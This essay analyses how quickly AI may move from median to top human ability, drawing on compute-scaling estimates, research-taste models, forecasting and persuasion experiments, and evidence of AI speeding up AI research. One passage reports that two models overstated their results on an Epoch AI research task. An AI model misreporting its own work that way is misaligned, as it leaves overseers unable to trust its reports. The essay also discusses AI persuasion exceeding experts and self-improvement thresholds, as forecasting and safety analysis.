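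This makes it unlikely that AI will suddenly pass humans in every ability at once, but it could make AI pass them more suddenly at a particular job. Suppose a job requires all ten skills in the example. Although the average across the skills rises steadily for more than four years, AI can't do the job even as well as the weakest worker until month 54, when the last skill enters the human range, and by month 55 it is better than everyone. If one weakness, such as poor visual perception, keeps AI from doing many jobs, fixing it could bring AI to human level in all of them at about the same time.

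How often this happens depends on whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Chess programs beat people by calculating further, long before they could judge positions as well as people did. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, however, skill at data analysis could not have helped in runs that produced no data. The four-ability model assumes that strengths compensate for weaknesses. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the software did not converge on an answer.

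## How much computing separates an ordinary professional from the best?

On current estimates, a model needs about 1 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute to go from matching an ordinary professional to matching the best in a large field. At the recent rate of growth, that would take eight months to three and a half years. The estimates differ because it is unclear how far each OOM moves a model up the range of human ability.

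Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made the most explicit guesses. He supposes that developers use each tenfold increase in computing (OOM) to run three times as many copies of the AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and make each copy more skilled. He expresses the gain in skill as a change of rank within a profession and in standard deviations (SDs).

### Rank and standard deviations

Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt guesses that each OOM improves a model's rank about 20-fold, at least once the model is in the top quarter of the profession. At that rate, a model as good as the 8,000th best engineer would need one more OOM to match the 400th best and another to match the 20th. To extend the scale past first place, Greenblatt imagines choosing the best person from several copies of the Earth. A tenfold improvement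 on first place would make the model as good as the best engineer from ten Earths.

Greenblatt guesses that ability rises by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude of computing, if ability within a profession follows a normal distribution. He says this figure sounds too precise, and that he means a bit above 1 with huge error bars. The table shows what each SD corresponds to in a profession of two million people.

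| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | about 317,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | about 45,500 | 7-fold |
| 3 | about 2,700 | 17-fold |
| 4 | about 63 | 43-fold |
| 5 | just above the best | 110-fold |

An SD is worth little in rank near the median and a great deal near the top. If a model starts at the median and gains C OOMs, the share of people who are still better than it shrinks roughly in proportion to

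20^(−C) if each OOM improves rank 20-fold

e^(−(1.2C)²/2) if each OOM adds 1.2 SDs

Under the rank rule, each additional order of magnitude (OOM) of computing improves a model's rank 20-fold. Under the SD rule, each OOM raises the model by 1.2 standard deviations, which improves its rank by a larger factor each time because a normal distribution thins out faster further above the median. The two rules agree for a model going from about 1.5 to 2.7 SDs above the median, where 1.2 SDs is a 20-fold improvement in rank. Higher up, the SD rule predicts faster progress. Going from the 1,000th best of two million people to the very best takes 2.3 OOMs under the rank rule but only 1.3 under the SD rule.

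Greenblatt expects rank to be the better guide near the level of the best humans, because past AI systems took longer to pass through that range than the SD rule would predict. Well above the human range he prefers SDs, because of Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today would have 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than it takes to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At 20-fold per OOM, a lead of 3 OOMs would make the program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, but a lead of 7 OOMs would make it as good as the best from about a billion. The example is therefore clear evidence against the rank rule only if the lead is smaller than 7 OOMs, or if no number of Earths would produce a human who could beat the program.

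### How many SDs each OOM adds

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people also take. Exam percentiles can be converted into SDs. Rising from the 50th percentile to the 84th is a gain of one SD, and so is rising from the 84th to the 98th. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differed by 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute, so the gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

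These SDs describe people who take exams, while the two million people in the table all belong to one profession and are probably more alike. If one SD among exam-takers equals two within the profession, each OOM moves a model twice as many SDs within the profession as among exam-takers. Greenblatt admits to mixing the two populations but thinks other errors matter more.

OpenAI's reasoning models suggest a similar figure, about ten times as much computing for each standard deviation (SD) of improvement. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one SD better than o1. The gains on the AIME mathematics exam were about the same. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much computing as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase in computing from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

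One reader objected that these factors of ten apply only to reinforcement learning, which may have been a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning took as much computing as pretraining for o3, it would have added only 10% to pretraining computing for o1 and 1% for o1-preview. Total computing would then have only doubled from o1-preview to o3 while ability rose by two standard deviations, a rate of nearly 7 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Greenblatt replied that the correction should be mild. He argued that the earlier models had received far too little reinforcement learning for this kind of problem, so most of the gain came from adding more of it, and scaling up pretraining as well would have given similar results.

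AlphaGo Zero improved faster, rising from about the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. If there are 100,000 players, the 1,000th best is 2.3 SDs above the median and the best is 4.3. Training for 40 hours takes 2.7 times as much computing as training for 15, or 0.43 OOMs more, so the program gained about 4.5 SDs per OOM. If there are a million players, it gained just under 4. Greenblatt's own range is 2 to 4, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and he thinks it might be closer to 1 for a program that couldn't search before each move.

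The highest estimate comes from human brains. One SD in brain size is about 12%, and people whose brains are that much larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12%, which would add about 6 SDs (20 × 0.3). Like Grace's chess calculation, this extends a pattern far beyond the data, in this case to brains much larger than any real human brain.

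The brain estimate also depends on how training compute grows with model size. Developers who make a model ten times larger usually train it on about ten times as much data, so training takes 100 times as much computing. That halves the estimate to 3 SDs per OOM. Brain size also may not cause all of the difference in IQ, because ageing and harmful mutations can both shrink a brain and make it work less well.

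### From the median to the best of two million

The best of two million professionals is about 5 SDs above the median. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. The crossing times are then as follows:

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | OOMs needed for 5 SDs | Time at 1.2 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly language models | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 | 1.25 | 1 year |
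| Brain size | 6 | 0.8 | 8 months |

The people, the 5 SDs between them and the growth in computing are the same in every row. If s is the number of SDs per OOM, the crossing time in years is

T = 5 / (1.2 × s)

The whole dispute over the width of the human range is therefore about s. The narrower the range, the larger s should be, so someone convinced by Yudkowsky's drawing should expect a large s. At the current growth rate of effective compute, s would have to be 50 for AI to cross the range in a month, and more than 200 for it to do so in a week. There is no evidence that s is near either value, so a crossing that short would require effective compute to grow much faster than it does now, as it might if AI sped up AI research.

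Evidence from language models deserves the most weight, since they are the systems whose progress we want to forecast and their gains came from successive models, each with its own training run. Greenblatt also gives it the most weight, and raises his figure only a little to account for the other estimates. He says that 1.2 SDs per OOM is his guess for AI that can already do all AI research, and that his figure for current models is probably substantially lower. At 1 SD per OOM, the crossing would take a little over four years. But his estimate assumes that some of each OOM goes into speed and extra copies. If developers put all of it into skill, he would expect 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, which gives about three years.

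Another reader of Greenblatt's post measured SDs per year without estimating computing. The reader used a test that expert virologists had also taken. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile of the experts and o3 at the 94th, a gain of 1.7 SDs. The reader calculated 0.9 SDs a year by dating GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI didn't announce it until that November. With the later date, the rate is about 1.2 SDs a year, and 5 SDs would take just over four years.

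Chess gives a similar value of s despite its much longer crossing time. At 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing, the 1,382 points between an average player and Magnus Carlsen correspond to 5.7 OOMs. If the best of a few million chess players is also about 5 SDs above the average, s is 0.9. Computing for chess grew by only one OOM every seven years, so 5.7 OOMs would take 40 years at that rate, compared with less than five years at 1.2 OOMs a year. On this measure, language models have crossed the human range faster than chess programs did mainly because their effective compute has grown faster.

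### From some tasks to all tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates a different gap, from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can match a human professional at all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs is a compromise between several rough estimates:

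- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computing as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which makes about 5 OOMs.
- Models in the GPT series seemed likely to solve some language tests about 4 OOMs before others, and economic tasks are more varied than tests.
- A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120, which seems enough to cross the gap. This suggests 1 or 2 OOMs, depending on whether the training data grows too.
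- If AI can learn 20% of tasks from practice that lasts seconds but needs practice that lasts months for the rest, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- Using AI for part of a job is often awkward. If employers wait until it can do nearly the whole job, the gap is smaller than the other estimates suggest.

As in Greenblatt's post, comparing brains gives a small compute gap and comparing models gives a larger one. Davidson points out that the brain comparison ignores AI's uneven skills, which might let a fairly limited AI do 20% of the work. The Astral Codex Ten review contains a similar judgement, based only on models, that going from 20% of jobs to all of them seems a bigger step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was about 2 OOMs.

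The report's best-known result is a median of 3 years to cross the gap. A gap of 4 OOMs would take 8 years to cross if effective compute grew by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, but it takes 5 years in Davidson's full model, where AI speeds up research and economic growth as it improves. The 3-year median comes from running the model many times with inputs drawn from a range of values. The median gap in those runs was only about 3.3 OOMs, because Davidson excluded combinations of inputs in which the gap is large but AI that does everything is easy to train. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

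Both computing and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, AI would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in 3.3 years even if it did not speed up its own development.

Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and Greenblatt's 4.2 are close only by coincidence. Davidson's gap ends when AI can match a professional at every task, which is roughly where Greenblatt's gap, from the median professional to the best, begins. Crossing one after the other would take about 8 OOMs, or nearly seven years at 1.2 OOMs a year. In practice the two gaps overlap, because AI passes the best people at some tasks while it still can't do others.

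### Research judgement in human SDs

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, applies human SDs to a single skill that its makers call research taste. This is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, who is 3.1 SDs higher, a taste of 3.7. The better researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. For a researcher z SDs above the median,

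taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model then moves AI up by a fixed number of SDs for each OOM of effective compute. The published figures for its middle case imply that taste rises by about a quarter of a doubling each time effective compute doubles. That works out to 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's 1.2.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the AI Futures Project used the speed at which AI had moved through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast taste improves. Its model therefore assumes a speed for crossing the human range, and its forecasts can't be used as evidence for that speed.

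The assumption that every SD is worth the same factor rests partly on a survey of 12 people. If the assumption is right, taste should rise as much per SD between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The survey answers implied a ratio of 1.01 between these two rates for a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 for a population of 100. This fits the assumption well, but the model's makers advise treating the result with great caution.

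*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured part of this skill directly by giving eight open-ended AI research problems to 20 models and 24 human experts. The participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

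The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, then began doubling every 3 months while models were still well below the experts. If this multiplier measures the same thing as taste in the AI Futures Model, the distance from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile is 1.9 doublings. AI would take 26 months to cover it at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. But the speed-up was in how quickly models reached a given result. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no clear speed-up.

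The problems also suited AI, because each came with a reliable way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The test doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on either, and some evidence suggests that models are worse at judging that. In an Anthropic test, models scored proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5's scores matched experts' preferences between pairs of proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

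*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that early results from TasteVal led Eli Lifland, one of the makers of the AI Futures Model, to raise two of his estimates. His estimate of the rate at which AI's taste improves went from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one went from 3.7 to 4. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo already used a rate of 3 and left it there. Even within this small team, estimates of how fast AI moves through the human range differ by about 30%.

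### SDs beyond the best human

Standard deviations of human ability may mean little outside the human range. A formula in the AI Futures Model implies that a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. One reader doubted that anyone could know this. A member of the team replied that the formula is a good approximation around the human range, and that the full model includes limits that slow the growth of research taste at very high levels.

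Under the model's definition, a superintelligent AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. If the best human is 5 SDs above the median professional, a superintelligent AI must be 15 SDs above. In a normal distribution, about one person in 3 × 10⁵⁰ is that able, so finding one would take more people than there are atoms in the Earth. The AI Futures Project defines such levels by imagining unlimited draws from parallel Earths, but Greenblatt suspects that human variation ends at 7 to 9 SDs.

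Suppose people's top running speeds average 5 metres a second, with an SD of 1. A car travelling at 55 metres a second is then 50 SDs above the average runner. No human could run that fast, but the figure still makes sense because speed can be measured in metres a second. Research judgement has no such unit, so beyond the best human there is no agreed way to say how much better 9 SDs is than 8.

This problem affects forecasts of superhuman AI far more than estimates of the crossing time, because up to about 5 SDs there are real people to compare AI with. Even within that range, a high score doesn't show that a model can do the job. GPT-4 outscored most law-school applicants but couldn't do a junior lawyer's work. If exams overstate where a model ranks in a profession, the 3.5 years may be how long AI takes to reach the top exam scores, and reaching the top of the profession could take longer.

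## What else could bend the curve near human level?

The crossing times estimated from computing assume that AI improves at a steady rate until it passes the best humans. Two things unrelated to what a model learns from in training could change that rate. Some tasks may leave little room to outperform the best people, in which case AI would stall near their level. And AI that can do AI research could speed up its own development.

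### Limits on people and limits on tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the first possibility in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI could beat people by as much as it does at chess. In a slide deck of the same name, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability:

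- computational limits, as in chess
- intrinsic limits, as in writing
- knowledge limits, as in medical research

Limits on human speed, limits intrinsic to a task and limits on existing knowledge would affect AI's progress differently. People are weak at chess compared with computers because they calculate slowly. Computers calculate faster, so their ratings kept rising past the human maximum. If a task has an intrinsic limit, and the best writers already write about as well as anyone could, AI will reach a ceiling in writing close to their level. A knowledge limit holds back people and AI alike, because nobody has the facts yet. An AI could read every published medical paper and still not know whether a new drug works. Near the edge of human knowledge, it could advance only as fast as someone ran the experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will rightly restrict experiments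 on people and organisations.

They argue that most tasks aren't like chess, because great speed rarely matters. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

They also deny that AI can be more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. This is true in chess but doesn't tell us much. As they point out, a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If human ability includes handing the task to an AI, no AI can ever be superhuman, so the useful comparison is with people who can't hand it over.

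It would be hard to show that the best novelists are near the limit of how good writing can be. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at two other tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest. Researchers have since run large tests of both, though neither test matches the prediction exactly.

### Forecasting

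Forecasting should have a ceiling somewhere, because some events are partly a matter of chance. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything anyone could find out, and a forecaster says q. If we score the forecast by its squared error, so that lower is better, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first term irreducible error. If p is 70%, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would do less than 5% better.

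But the irreducible part depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose more research would split a batch of questions with a 70% probability into two equal groups, one at 90% and one at 50%. The irreducible error would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17. An AI might lower it this way by reading far more than a person can. We would therefore need experiments to find out how close people are to the limit.

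Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
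| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then nearly caught up, and have stayed roughly level since. We would expect to see this if both teams were close to a ceiling, but also if the bots were on their way past the humans. The bots gained about 19 points in the roughly nine months before spring 2026. At that pace they would have gained roughly another 8 by the summer, but they gained only 1. A rough 95% interval for that last change, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 8, so a slowdown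 is likely but not certain. The earlier pace is uncertain too. Metaculus notes that the true gap might have been about 15 points throughout the first four seasons, which would make the jump smaller and the slowdown less clear.

The results suggest that the professionals still had room to improve. In spring 2026 they did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but on many of the others the bots won by larger margins. If both teams had reached the limit of accuracy, their forecasts would have been almost identical. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

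Results are similarly close in other contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September.

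A result from ForecastBench fits a ceiling better. *The copier line*, an analysis of its scores, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If neither people nor AI can improve on the market price, it may already reflect most of what anyone can know. But a market price combines many people's views, so it is a harder standard than the best individual. Proving a small advantage over it would also require very many questions.

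Forecasting skill has no absolute scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. The contests that do this mostly use questions about a single event. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on those questions, but he considers it an open question how well AI does at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

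So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held for teams of forecasters. Another year of contests would test it properly, because AI will have improved a great deal by then, while the ceiling, if there is one, won't have moved much.

### Persuasion

AI is already much better than the best humans at changing people's opinions by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

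| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

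Even the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 5 points above a random member of the public and 4 points below the AI. If this kind of persuasion has a ceiling, it is at least about 4 points above the best human, which is most of the size of the gap between the best human and a random member of the public.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims a persuader made was a very good predictor of the persuasive effect, better than the number of accurate claims.

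This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. When instructed to write short messages, the AI was no more persuasive than the best debaters, which is consistent with a limit on how convincing a short message can be. It isn't strong evidence for such a limit, though, because a system trained to write short messages might do better. The result also counts against their broader claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas, since people turned out to have a computational limit in text persuasion, as they do in chess, even though the two tasks seem different.

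In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. However, the canvassers worked by text rather than face to face.

This doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly and lose little by giving up a small bonus. Nobody has shown that AI is better than people at talking someone into serious harm, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

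The effects also faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. How long a single conversation's effect lasts may be closer to a real limit than how large it is at first.

### A ceiling or a full test

Scores can also flatten as they approach a test's maximum. Suppose three successive models score 98%, 99% and 99.5%. Progress seems to be stopping, although each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right will score only 99%, and the last improvement will not show.

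Narayanan and Kapoor compare researchers to mountaineers who reach what they thought was the summit, see that it was a false one, and set out for the next. Researchers can reach the next summit quickly. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's score on a test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

One way round the problem is to measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR, the testing organisation behind the time horizons discussed earlier, hired programmers and timed them. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours, or 5,400 times as long. A scale in hours has no upper limit, but METR can only measure as far as its longest tasks allow. It was near that limit by the time of Claude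 Mythos Preview, which could do tasks that take at least 16 hours. Going further requires new tasks, and timing people on month-long ones would mean paying them for a month of work.

A harder test of the same skill usually shows whether a ceiling in scores reflects a limit on the skill or only on the original test. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems in the same month, so it could still improve at mathematics. In draughts, perfect play secures at least a draw, so no harder opponent exists and the game itself sets the limit. In forecasting, it is difficult to tell what causes a ceiling. A question can be harder because it needs more skill or because the answer is closer to pure chance, and the scores of people and bots will look similar either way.

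### How AI could speed up its own progress

The second possible bend goes upward. AI research takes labour and computing power. While AI can only assist researchers, the number of skilled people limits how much research gets done. Once AI can replace them, a company can have as many researchers as its chips can run. These AI researchers produce a better AI, which is a better researcher, and so on. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which this loop compresses many years of progress into months.

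The loop depends on human level only because people now do the research. A simple calculation shows how much the last part of the work matters. Suppose research consists of steps done one after another, AI does a share f of them instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
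| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first 50% of research work doubles the pace of research, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, though that step covers less than a fifth as much of the work. If AI's last weakness as a researcher is, say, choosing good questions, fixing it would speed up research more than any earlier improvement.

The formula leaves out computing power, which researchers need for their experiments. Ten times as much labour with the same chips won't produce ten times the progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8 times. Anthropic's own estimate was much higher, at about ten times the productivity gain it had observed.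 The author takes this to mean about 40-fold and finds it hard to believe.

These guesses lead to very different forecasts. Suppose AI matches researchers and a company suddenly has 100 times as much research labour. If the pace of progress doubles with every fivefold increase in labour, progress will be about 7 times faster. If doubling the pace takes an eightfold increase, progress will be between 4 and 5 times faster, and if it takes a 40-fold increase, only 2.4 times faster. These figures may be too high, because a hundred extra researchers tend to achieve less than one team working a hundred times as fast.

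### Signs that the loop has started

Anthropic reports the largest effect. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Anthropic's own model led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic's estimate uses ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work.

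METR, an outside team, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether any of this made progress faster. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training computing didn't explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. That is more than the 1.35 times in the table for a 26% share, presumably because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

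If METR is right, Anthropic's earlier 40-fold figure was much too high, unless its staff have become dozens of times as productive. But METR's estimate is far from firm. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it.

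The choice of baseline could also explain part of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The faster progress that Epoch AI found with reasoning models began partway through that period, so the baseline mixes slow progress with fast and makes later progress look more unusual than it is. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

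Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect appeared very recently or the company was measuring something else in October.

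Tests of separate research skills suggest why the companies' results might differ. In TasteVal, which used problems with a clear way to score progress, Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of its experiments than the best human expert. Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

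AI therefore seems to be better than experts at some parts of the work and far worse at others. By the formula above, the weak parts will soon limit the overall pace. A company whose progress comes mostly from many small, measurable improvements would gain more from today's AI than one that depends on new ideas.

### Whether the loop has a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. They note that AI development already relies heavily on AI. The evidence so far supports them. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose over months, and the speed-up METR estimated came while models still couldn't do much of what researchers do. AI therefore doesn't have to match people at everything before it can contribute to its own development.

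Progress that starts gradually may not stay gradual. There may still be a threshold that depends on how quickly research gets harder, not on any level of ability. Suppose AI does all the research, and call one year's progress at the old pace a step. Each step doubles the AI's speed, but the next step takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first step takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. Any number of these steps would fit into four years, so something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the acceleration. If each step instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, so progress slows down even though no human is holding it back.

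Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on METR's assessment, says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition is very uncertain, since the estimate the extrapolation starts from could be anywhere between almost no speed-up and a threefold one.

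Companies have nevertheless begun to set their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might be about to meet this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such thresholds help companies decide when to take precautions, but they don't mark a point where progress itself changes.

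The loop would begin to matter when AI became good enough at AI research, whatever its level in other skills, so it would not bend every curve at human level. In chess, that point comes decades after AI passed the best human, and in mathematics AI has already reached the top of the human range. The loop would shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range only in skills where it is still within or below that range.

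For those, the effect could be large. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, going from the median professional to the best of two million takes about three and a half years, by the estimate from language models. If progress were twice as fast, it would take 21 months. Getting there in one month would require progress 42 times as fast. By the simple formula, AI would then have to do nearly 98% of the research instantly, with no shortage of computing. Nothing measured so far is close to that.

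Even then, AI would pass human level slowly in some areas. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's caution that a self-improving AI would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.
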